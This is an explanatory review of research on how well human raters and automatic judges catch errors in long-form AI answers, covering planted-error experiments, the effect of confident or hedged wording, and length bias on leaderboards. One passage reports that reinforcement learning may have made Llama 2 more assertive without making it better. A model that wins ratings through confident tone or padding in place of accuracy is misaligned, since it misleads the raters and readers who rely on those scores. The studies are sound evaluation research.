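| Raters | Definitions | Agreement that there is an error | Agreement on how serious |
|---|---|---|---|
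| Raters in the 2022 study | 300 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Psychology PhD students | 300 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Medical students | 174, medicine | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Physics raters | 42, physics | 0.79 | 0.37 |

The raters with training in the field agreed more often about whether a definition was wrong. Part of the improvement may come from the material, because Florescu and colleagues do not report how well the psychologists agreed on the medical and physics definitions alone. Each group also had only two raters, and the definitions were far shorter than a long-form answer. The physics raters still agreed only weakly on how serious the problems were, even though both had flagged 93 percent of the definitions. One expert rater said that studying medicine had taught them to expect complete and precise information, so training may make raters stricter as well as better informed.

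The choice of raters also affected which system looked best. In the 2022 study, both raters found errors in 16 percent of one system's definitions, 33 percent of another's and 67 percent of the third's. For the psychology students, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, so a developer relying on them would have seen almost no difference between the systems. The earlier ratings may not have been the correct ones, particularly since the study's own authors did some of the rating. The psychology students also worked fast. They reported spending about three hours on a task planned for six, or about 36 seconds per definition.

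Specialists can also misjudge claims in their own field. Without assistance, those in the study by Huang and colleagues misjudged about four in ten of the hidden claims.

There is less evidence on whether good writing hides errors from experts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) argues that medical errors are hard to spot when the terminology is correct and the reasoning seems coherent, and that experts are more likely than others to catch them. GPT-3's "natural clotting mechanism" is an error of this kind, because the phrase reads smoothly and each word belongs to the subject. None of the comparisons in this section varied the quality of the writing while keeping an answer's errors the same, so they cannot separate the effect of good prose from the difficulty of the facts.

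## Do raters notice planted mistakes?

Researchers can test whether raters catch errors by planting some. They alter a sound answer in one respect, then see whether raters prefer the original or mark the altered sentence as wrong. The researchers therefore know the right verdict, which they didn't in the comparisons between doctors, lawyers and language models. Planting an error also takes less work than finding one because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the researcher only has to confirm that a change made a claim wrong, not verify one from scratch. A good experiment also includes unaltered text, because a rater who marked everything as wrong would catch every error.

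### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji selected 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how best to deal with stress, from a published set of 80. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Six answers had about 100 words: one was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors, one had about three major factual errors, one had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and one had the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. The other six were of the same types but had about 50 words. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors it had been told to make, so the researchers read every answer and edited it where necessary.

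The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. In the published example, the answer with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation guided by a professional "like John Zen". The answer with major errors gives advice that raters could reject without expertise or a search engine: ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all in the United States, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99 percent. Another 20 people judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each comparison. This second group only needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so "degree holders" describes them better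 than Wu and Aji's term, "experts." GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, also acted as judges.

Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which the formula given earlier turns into expected win rates. Among the crowd workers, the correct 100-word answer had a rating of 1091 and the one with major errors 1025, so the correct answer should win

1 / (1 + 10^((1025 − 1091) / 400)) = 0.59

or 59 percent of the time, with ties counting half. The table gives the same calculation for the correct 100-word answer against six others.

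| Fault in the other answer | Crowd workers | Degree holders | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

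The crowd workers hardly distinguished between minor and major errors. Neither they nor the degree holders paid much attention to a single minor error, which could be reasonable, because an invented meditation teacher does little harm to otherwise good advice. The major errors are a better test, and the degree holders did far better on them than the crowd workers. GPT-4 did better still, but it had written the errors itself. Wu and Aji included Claude-1 partly because GPT-4 might favour its own text.

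The crowd workers' results are roughly what people would produce if they glanced at both answers without reading either closely, because length is the only fault in the table visible at a glance. Some may have clicked at random, which would pull every figure in their column towards 50 percent, but this can't fully explain the results because they favoured the longer answer about as strongly as the degree holders did. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results well either, since they were almost as tolerant of bad grammar as of bad advice. The paper's title, *Style Over Substance*, therefore describes its crowd workers poorly unless "style" means length.

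### Are false answers preferred to short ones?

According to the paper's abstract, raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This depends on who was judging and how serious the errors were. The crowd workers gave the 100-word answer with major errors 1025 points and the correct 50-word answer 970, so they would be expected to prefer the false one 58 percent of the time. The degree holders gave these answers 892 and 1029, which lowers the expected figure to 31 percent. They also rated the ungrammatical answer far above the one with major errors (1108 to 892), while the crowd workers rated the two almost equally.

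The abstract's claim about length holds for both groups when the longer answer has only one minor error. Each group should prefer that answer to the short correct one about 65 percent of the time. A reader who wants several ways to deal with stress might reasonably prefer it too, so this is weak evidence that the raters were misled.

Wu and Aji read GPT-4's written explanations and found that it sometimes detected major errors in the longer answer but still preferred it to the short correct one. Human raters may do this too, but they gave no reasons for their choices, so we cannot tell whether they missed the errors or noticed them without penalising them.

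Length helped answers of every type. Averaged over the six types, the 100-word version led the 50-word version by 93 points among crowd workers, 154 among degree holders and 316 with GPT-4 as judge. These leads correspond to win rates of 63, 71 and 86 percent. The ratings suggest that crowd workers were the least biased towards length, whereas Wu and Aji describe degree holders that way, based on how often each group chose the longer answer.

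The degree holders' figures are much less certain than the crowd workers'. The degree holders made only 200 comparisons across 66 pairs of versions, or about three per pair, so the 83 percent in the table depends mostly on how the two versions did against others. Each version also appeared in only about 33 comparisons, which may have left its rating too close to the starting value of 1000 and made the degree holders' preferences look weaker than they were. Chance could easily produce a gap of 20 or 30 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 270.

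Raters also often disagreed on individual comparisons. Crowd workers and degree holders agreed barely more than chance on the comparisons both groups judged (kappa = 0.08). Degree holders and GPT-4 agreed about as little (0.09), although both gave low ratings to answers with major errors. The two language models agreed more with each other (0.51). Averaging many judgments can produce a sensible ranking even when single judgments are unreliable.

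### Rating accuracy separately

If raters notice errors but let detail outweigh them, asking about accuracy separately should help. Wu and Aji tested this by collecting new, separate judgments on which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful, and which had better language. They calculated Elo ratings for each question.

GPT-4's rankings changed a lot when it judged accuracy alone. On the single question, it had scored the 100-word answer with several minor errors above the short correct one (1206 to 1096). On accuracy, it scored the short correct answer higher (1158 to 993). It also reversed the order of the answers with major errors and those with bad grammar.

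The crowd workers did not improve. Asked only about accuracy, they gave a short correct answer a rating of 963 and a short answer with several major errors 955, which implies that they would prefer the correct one 51 percent of the time. Their ratings also imply that they would prefer a correct 100-word answer to a correct 50-word one 63 percent of the time. The degree holders' ratings imply that they would prefer the correct short answer to the one with errors 81 percent of the time, and the longer correct answer to the shorter one 69 percent of the time. They spotted the errors, but they also rated longer answers as more accurate. Favouring length may not be a mistake if they thought the short answers left out necessary qualifications.

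The crowd workers' ratings for language imply that they would prefer the correct answer to the ungrammatical one only 56 percent of the time. This makes it harder to argue that they read carefully and only lacked the knowledge to judge facts. Wu and Aji suggest that people may be insensitive to grammatical errors. The degree holders were not much better, at 66 percent, but GPT-4 almost always preferred the correct answer.

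Asking raters about each quality separately also did not make their judgments fully independent. The answers with major factual errors had no deliberate language mistakes, yet GPT-4 rated their language 995, compared with 1415 for the correct answers. The degree holders also rated their language lower, by 99 points. Wu and Aji's definition of good language included clarity and coherence, so advice as strange as Floga might fairly lose some points. But a gap of 420 points suggests that GPT-4's assessment of the content affected its language rating.

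### When raters know where to look

A rater can choose the better of two answers without looking for mistakes. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters could spot mistakes more directly when selecting them for *LONGEVAL*, a study of how to evaluate long summaries. (Krishna also led the random-document experiment described earlier.) Candidates read a summary of a science fiction story with one clause highlighted, and decided whether the story supported that clause. The researchers had altered half of the clauses by negating them or swapping one name for another, and had checked that the story did not support the altered versions. In a similar example from the study's instructions, a summary says that Lemuel knocks down Retief, when in the story Retief knocks down Lemuel.

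Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating above 90 percent scored 62 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A group that knew the answer to about a quarter of the items and guessed on the rest would score the same. The kappa among three raters was 0.15. Freelancers hired through Upwork, who had professional writing experience, scored 90 percent with a kappa of 0.71.

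This comparison is cleaner than Wu and Aji's because the right answer was in the story and neither group needed outside knowledge. The difference must come from reading skill, effort or both. Stories in this collection average about 5,200 words, so workers paid by the task have good reason to skim, while the freelancers were trying out for a longer job at $15 or more an hour and had an incentive to read carefully. Only six of the nine who took the test reached the 85 percent needed to be hired. If the 90 percent figure covers only those six, part of the gap comes from selection.

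In a second test, Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses and edited the surrounding summaries to match, so that raters could not find an error from a contradiction within the summary alone. Raters still judged 93 percent of the altered and unaltered clauses correctly. Highlighting relevant sentences in the story did not raise their accuracy. Careful readers can catch nearly every error of this kind when they have the source, know which clause to check and have only one question to answer. Raters choosing between two long answers usually have none of these advantages.

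Asking crowd workers to search for errors can also produce false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers on the platform Prolific compared short texts with longer source texts and marked errors in the short ones. Only 24 percent passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. When domain experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. The study did not use planted errors, but it shows why a high detection rate can mislead if false alarms are not counted.

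### Planted errors in research reports

Huang and colleagues planted errors that were much closer to those a real system makes. They first studied how deep research systems went wrong, then altered sentences from real reports in the same ways. Some changes involved sources, such as attributing a finding to the wrong paper. Others reversed cause and effect, merged two separate facts into a misleading one, extended a result to a field it did not cover, or dropped a necessary qualification.

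Of the 143 hidden claims in the specialists' test, 120 were altered and 23 were supported. The specialists judged about 87 of them correctly, or 60.8 percent, while a person who called every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84 percent. If the 87 included all 23 supported claims, the specialists caught 64 of the altered ones, or 53 percent. If the 87 included none of the supported claims, they caught 73 percent. They therefore missed somewhere between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

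The specialists had written the reports' questions themselves, on subjects in which they had published. They knew that the task contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them. They also said they were confident in their judgments. About a month after they finished, the researchers showed them the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the specialists agreed with 99.3 percent of the intended verdicts. People may go along with a verdict once they have seen it, but agreement this high suggests that they had missed the errors, not that they had a different idea of what counts as one. (They did much better when they could review evidence gathered by automatic checkers, a kind of help that a later section discusses.)

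*DREAM* (2026) planted faults in the reasoning of research reports, such as circular arguments, while keeping the prose fluent, and used automatic judges to score the reports. Scores from an existing method called RACE fell by only about 9 percent on average, and RACE often rated a flawed report above the sound one. Scores from a method designed to test reasoning fell by about 40 percent. No people rated these reports, so the result is not direct evidence about human raters, but it means that replacing them with an automatic judge would not necessarily solve the problem.

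### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors can be too easy to find. Someone told to write a major error tends to produce an obvious one, and a swapped name contradicts the source. A language model's own mistakes are usually more plausible, because the model produces words likely to appear in that context. If crowd workers overlook Floga, they will probably also overlook GPT-3's "natural clotting mechanism". A high score on planted errors is less informative than a low one. The freelancers' 90 percent on altered summaries does not mean they would catch 90 percent of the errors in a medical answer.

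*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared planted and natural errors using an automatic system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. The system withheld 70 to 90 percent of answers with planted errors of the kinds that a language model had to judge, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of unaltered correct answers, so it barely separated natural errors from correct answers. People reading prose may behave differently, but they could show the same gap, and researchers could measure it by testing them on both kinds of error.

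Planted errors can also be harder to notice than real ones. A weak system's mistakes often come with other problems, such as the wandering and repetition that gave away the generated ELI5 answers. Changing one word in a good answer adds an error without those problems. Newer systems write fluently even when they are wrong, so for them planted errors may be more realistic.

The share of claims that are wrong also affects how well raters do. Of the claims that Huang and colleagues had not altered, 27 percent were unsupported, in a sample that deliberately favoured important claims and those an automatic checker doubted. Of the hidden claims, 84 percent were wrong. A specialist who expected most of a report to be sound would give doubtful claims the benefit of the doubt, which is sensible for an ordinary report but would lead them to miss errors in the hidden test.

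Wu and Aji's design also leaves open whether good writing hides errors, because they gave answers factual errors or language errors but never both. Raters might have been more suspicious of Floga in clumsy English. Length is the only surface feature they combined with factual errors. Among degree holders, the correct answer's win rate against the one with major errors was 83 percent at 100 words and 76 percent at 50, so the extra length did not seem to hide the errors.

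But 100 words is short for a long-form answer, and three errors is a lot for that length. A rater who reads any two sentences is likely to see one. In a report with hundreds of claims, a rater who checks a few can easily miss the only serious error. Crowd workers did badly on Wu and Aji's short answers, and they would probably do even worse at catching errors in a full report.

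## Does a confident tone hide errors?

Wu and Aji's experiment did not settle whether good writing hides errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to testing this by varying assertiveness, or how confidently an answer states its claims.

They first ran a study to find out what an overall score measures. Raters on Prolific judged 900 responses from four language models and from people. Each request was to summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. One group of raters checked each response for ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals, repetition, irrelevance and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting information in the request. These raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group scored each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought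 important.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to predict the scores from the errors:

predicted score = c − w₁ × refusal − w₂ × factual error − w₃ × inconsistency − …

Each error term is 1 if the raters found that error and 0 if they didn't, so each weight w is the number of points by which the error lowers the score. The method, Lasso, sets a weight to zero when an error type improves the prediction too little. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

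A refusal probably should lower the score more than a factual error, since it makes the whole response useless, while a how-to guide with one wrong detail may still help. The people giving overall scores also had no instruction to check facts. They earned 30 pence per pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than 85 seconds. The weights also cover only the errors that crowd workers marked, and the second study suggests that crowd workers missed most errors. The regression is therefore good evidence that overall scores carry little information about accuracy, but weaker evidence that raters don't care about it.

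### An answer to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also included a test in which one of the two responses answered a different request. For example, a rater might see a question about making gin followed by a guide to cleaning windows. The guide is irrelevant, but just as accurate as it would be under its own question.

Raters gave the misplaced response a lower score more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it down for relevance and consistency with the request, but not for repetition, refusal or formatting. However, they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, despite instructions to judge factuality regardless of the request.

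Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of a response and let it influence their specific ratings. Some raters may instead have called the window guide "factually incorrect" because it was the wrong answer to a question about gin, but that would not explain why they also found more self-contradictions. The general impression did not affect every rating. Raters may have relied on it mainly for false claims and contradictions, which take more work to find than repetition or refusal.

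Checking for errors also influenced overall scores. Raters who checked for errors gave overall scores that tracked almost every type of error more closely than the scores of people who had not been looking for errors.

### Cautious and assertive responses

For the second study, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the requests. They told the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple words, as if for a child, or to use technical language. A fifth version had no added instruction. Five models produced 1,500 responses in total. Separate groups of crowd workers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each response was.

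An instruction about tone can also change a response's accuracy, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 percent of responses under the cautious instruction.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd workers | Inconsistency, researchers |
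|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors in about twice as many assertive responses as cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive responses as cautious ones. Of the responses with factual errors, the crowd workers caught at most about 9 percent of the assertive ones and 57 percent of the cautious ones. These figures assume that every mark was correct, so the true rates may be lower.

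Raters' lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because the pattern was the same for inconsistency, which they could check against the request. They even missed repetition, marking it in 1.2 percent of assertive responses when the researchers found it in 10.5 percent. Technical language did not have the same effect on factual errors. The crowd workers found about as many in complex responses as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer.

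The researchers' percentages are uncertain because they come from few responses. The cautious version gave 6 false responses out of 48 and the assertive one gave 14 out of 57, a difference that chance could easily produce. But even equal error rates would not explain why the crowd workers marked far fewer errors in the assertive text.

The crowd figures are also based on majority votes. Four people judged each response, and an error that only one of them marked did not count. This probably happened often. The reported agreement on factuality in the first study (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa) implies that two raters disagreed about at least 18 percent of responses, yet the majority found factual errors in only about 6 percent. Some individual crowd workers were therefore probably better at spotting errors than the table suggests, or at least more inclined to suspect them.

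More seriously, the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave an assertive response with a list of ingredients and steps. Its cautious response explained how to make regular gin instead, and wrongly said that distilling removes the alcohol. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters saw different claims in each tone, so the errors in the assertive responses may have been harder to find regardless of tone. Showing raters the same false claim in both tones would test whether the tone itself hides errors.

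The researchers supplied the "expert" labels themselves. They were not domain experts in this report's sense, and they knew what they were testing. They describe their labels as useful estimates, not unbiased ratings. Of the three kinds of request, only the how-to questions resemble long-form question answering.

### Are assertive responses rated higher?

Crowd workers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so the two ratings share a little under half of their variation. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether assertiveness makes a response seem better or quality makes it seem more assertive.

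The correlation may also reflect legitimate judgments of quality. Under "Persuasiveness," raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good product description is supposed to be persuasive. Cautious responses also deserved some of their low scores, since the researchers found relevance errors in 14.6 percent of them, compared with 5.3 percent of assertive ones. The results for missed errors are much better evidence that tone misleads raters.

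Hosking and colleagues also compared models trained in different ways. At the same quality score, responses from Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, were more assertive than those from the other models, while Command 52B's were the least assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scoring new answers as the model produced them. Cohere, the company behind Command, had fine-tuned its model on preference scores without this step. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call the evidence preliminary. The models differ in size, data and developer, and any of these could explain the gap. (A later section looks at training effects in general.)

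### How confident do readers feel?

In other experiments, people decide whether to believe an answer instead of rating its quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. It compared these estimates with the probability the model itself assigned to its answer, which readers could not see.

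When the models explained their answers in their usual way, readers overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. To measure the mismatch, Steyvers and colleagues grouped answers by how confident readers were and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. For GPT-3.5, the average difference was about 29 percentage points, both for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic and for those who didn't.

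Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, readers' confidence was higher for the correct answer about 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time.

The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. They assigned these versions regardless of whether the answer was correct. Readers were more confident in answers with more confident wording or longer explanations, whose median length ranged from 64 to 115 words depending on the model. But the extra text did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They ranked the correct one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations, and 57 percent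 of the time with only a statement of how sure the model was.

A plain statement can seem confident even without words like "definitely". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. Models usually answer in plain statements, and the crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also missed most factual errors in responses generated without instructions about tone.

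In a longer version of the game, people saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on them. Five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds lowered their scores, which stayed lower in the remaining 30 rounds, when the AI's wording again matched its accuracy.

### Do hedges make readers more accurate?

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that hedges can help. In the study, 404 crowd workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. For one group, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at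 random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9 percent of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8 percent, and impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9 percent, though the second increase was not significant. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2 percent right, about the same as the first-person group. The next table shows how often people were correct when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

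| What people saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

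First-person hedges made readers more accurate as well as less trusting. The AI was right half of the time, so a loss of trust that applied equally to right and wrong answers would not have made them more accurate. Readers who saw these hedges were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges). They were more accurate even when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge (43.6 percent against 33.0 percent), so part of the benefit may have come from becoming more cautious in general.

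The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these differences are real (they come from an exploratory analysis), randomly placed hedges stop helping once the AI is right about 74 percent of the time, because 0.74 × 3.0 roughly equals 0.26 × 8.4. With a more accurate system, hedges need to fall mainly on wrong answers to help.

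*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where people worked with an AI partner over several turns. When the researchers put hedges only on the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34 percent of those turns instead of 59 percent, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and what people accepted did not change significantly.

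Steyvers and colleagues had also examined what happens when hedges match a model's confidence, but only by simulation, selecting the cases in which the wording happened to match. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, readers who rejected the model's choice were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right in 39 percent of those cases.

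Hedges improved readers' answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, probably because the readers could respond to the warning by looking things up. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others.

However, some ways of showing uncertainty can discourage checking. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking which relations in an answer were uncertain led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People may have taken these marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

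Hedges also affect readers differently across languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness rather than a warning.

These experiments all used questions with short, definite answers. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and readers can't tell from a hedge at the beginning which of them to check. Developers who rely on preference judgments may also have little reason to add hedges, because Zhou and colleagues found that the people who supplied such judgments for training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Raters could therefore prefer an answer that sounds more certain to one that would make readers more accurate.

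## Do raters reward length and coherence for their own sake?

Raters usually prefer longer answers, but longer answers also usually contain more information. In the Moon example, Answer A was longer partly because it explained how the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's rotation. A rater who chose it may have wanted that explanation or may just have liked the look of a fuller paragraph, and her vote would be the same either way. Coherence is similarly hard to isolate, because an answer that wanders is unpleasant to read and often fails to address the question.

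To separate length from content, a researcher could pad an answer with words that add nothing and see whether raters rate it differently. Researchers have rarely done this with human raters. Most of the evidence comes from statistical analysis of votes that people cast for other purposes.

### Adding length to the Bradley-Terry model

Public leaderboards try to separate style from content with a method called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for Chatbot Arena. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two systems, a and b. Style control adds a term for the difference between the two answers:

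P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly votes follow that difference. The calculation of z starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with length counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1020 = 0.02). LMSYS then normalise the result so that different features have comparable coefficients. Headings, bold text and lists each get a z and a γ of their own. Logistic regression fits all the coefficients and strengths together, and the strengths then estimate how the systems would rank if their answers had the same length and layout.

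| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

When LMSYS controlled for both length and layout, Grok-2 mini fell from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS conclude that length is the dominant factor and layout is secondary. The coefficients support this, but layout still mattered for some models. Controlling for layout alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up two.

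The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression also included length. Length therefore accounted for most of the apparent preference for lists, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The length coefficient could also fall if the regression included a good measure of completeness.

### Do researchers care less about length?

*SciArena* applies the same kind of model to votes by researchers and compares its length coefficient with those from Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena (which tests models that can handle images) and Search Arena (where the models search the web). *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also gives a separate figure for factual lookups, such as who invented the lambda calculus. The last column of the table shows how often the longer answer should win when two equally strong systems give answers that differ in length by one unit.

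| Votes | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.33 | 58% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

A 4-percentage-point advantage in a single vote is small, but it can change leaderboard rankings. On the usual Elo scale, a coefficient of 0.141 is worth about 24 points per unit, roughly the gap between first and second place on SciArena in January 2026 (1151 and 1126).

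It is harder to say whether the researchers really cared less about length, because the two platforms' coefficients may be in different units. LMSYS do not define "normalize", and *SciArena* does not state how it scaled length. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is common in such regressions, its size depends on how much the paired answers on each platform differ in length. Suppose the relative difference is typically 0.2 on one platform (600 words against 400) and 0.1 on another (550 against 450). Voters who cared equally about length would produce a coefficient half as large on the second platform. SciArena gives both models the same passages and instructions, which could make their answers more alike in length, so some of the gap between 0.33 and 0.141 may reflect differences in the answers rather than in the voters.

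Layout probably explains little of the gap. SciArena tells models to write plain text and uses another model to remove any remaining formatting, but on Chatbot Arena the length coefficient hardly changed when LMSYS controlled for layout. Question type seems to matter more, since the public's coefficient for factual lookups was almost as low as the researchers' overall figure. But few SciArena questions are lookups. About a third ask for an explanation of a concept, and most of the others ask about the state of a field or its unsolved problems. If the units are similar, then, the researchers were less drawn to length than the public, even though their questions called for long answers.

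*SciArena* takes its low coefficient for length as a sign that its votes are more reliable, but that follows only if the extra length was useless to the voters. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues favoured longer answers more than WebGPT's raters did, and that alone doesn't make them less reliable. The experts in that study and on SciArena also read very different answers. Some of the answers in Xu and colleagues' study were very short, so the shorter of a pair could easily have left out something important. On SciArena, both answers come from much stronger models that can draw on the same 30 passages, so the shorter one is more likely to be complete. Xu and colleagues also counted raw choices, whereas SciArena's Bradley-Terry model accounts for differences in quality between systems.

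### Why the regression cannot isolate length

LMSYS describe their analysis as observational and warn that length may correlate with quality. They give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes a model's answer longer and often better. Miroyan and colleagues also call their results correlational.

A hypothetical case shows how large the problem can be. Suppose raters care only about completeness, each unit of completeness adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, and length and completeness have a correlation of 0.6. A regression that includes length but omits completeness will give length a coefficient of about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is close to the figure for Search Arena, yet a developer who padded every answer would gain no votes from these raters.

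Including the systems' strengths reduces the problem but does not remove it. A strength reflects the average quality of a system's answers, but the same system answers some questions more fully than others. Style control can also overcorrect. If a system writes long answers because it is thorough, the regression may attribute some of the effect of its thoroughness to length and rank it too low. Adding more surface features does not help with this. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and five levels of sentiment, but none of these features measures what an answer covers.

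### Nine qualities in one regression

*LFQA-HP-1M*, published in February 2026, does include a measure of completeness. It describes its 1.3 million preferences as human annotations, but most of them come from votes on internet forums. The researchers combined 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, about 17,000 comparisons from a collection by Xu and colleagues, and a large set of replies from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Even if the filter for long-form questions had removed nothing from the first two sources, they would make up only about 4 percent of the total. In the forum data, one reply counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. The people who voted for it may never have read the other reply.

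For the regression, the researchers drew a more balanced sample of about 5,000 pairs, though 70 percent still came from forums. They scored every answer automatically on nine criteria and used the differences between the two answers' scores to predict which one people preferred.

| Criterion | Weight | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 | Language model |
| Completeness | 0.41 | Language model |
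| Conciseness | 0.17 | Software that measures lexical density |
| Use of examples | 0.12 | Language model |
| Fluency | 0.09 | Language model |
| Factuality | 0.05 | VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method |
| Specificity | 0.04 | Trained classifier |
| Grammar | −0.04 | Grammar checker |
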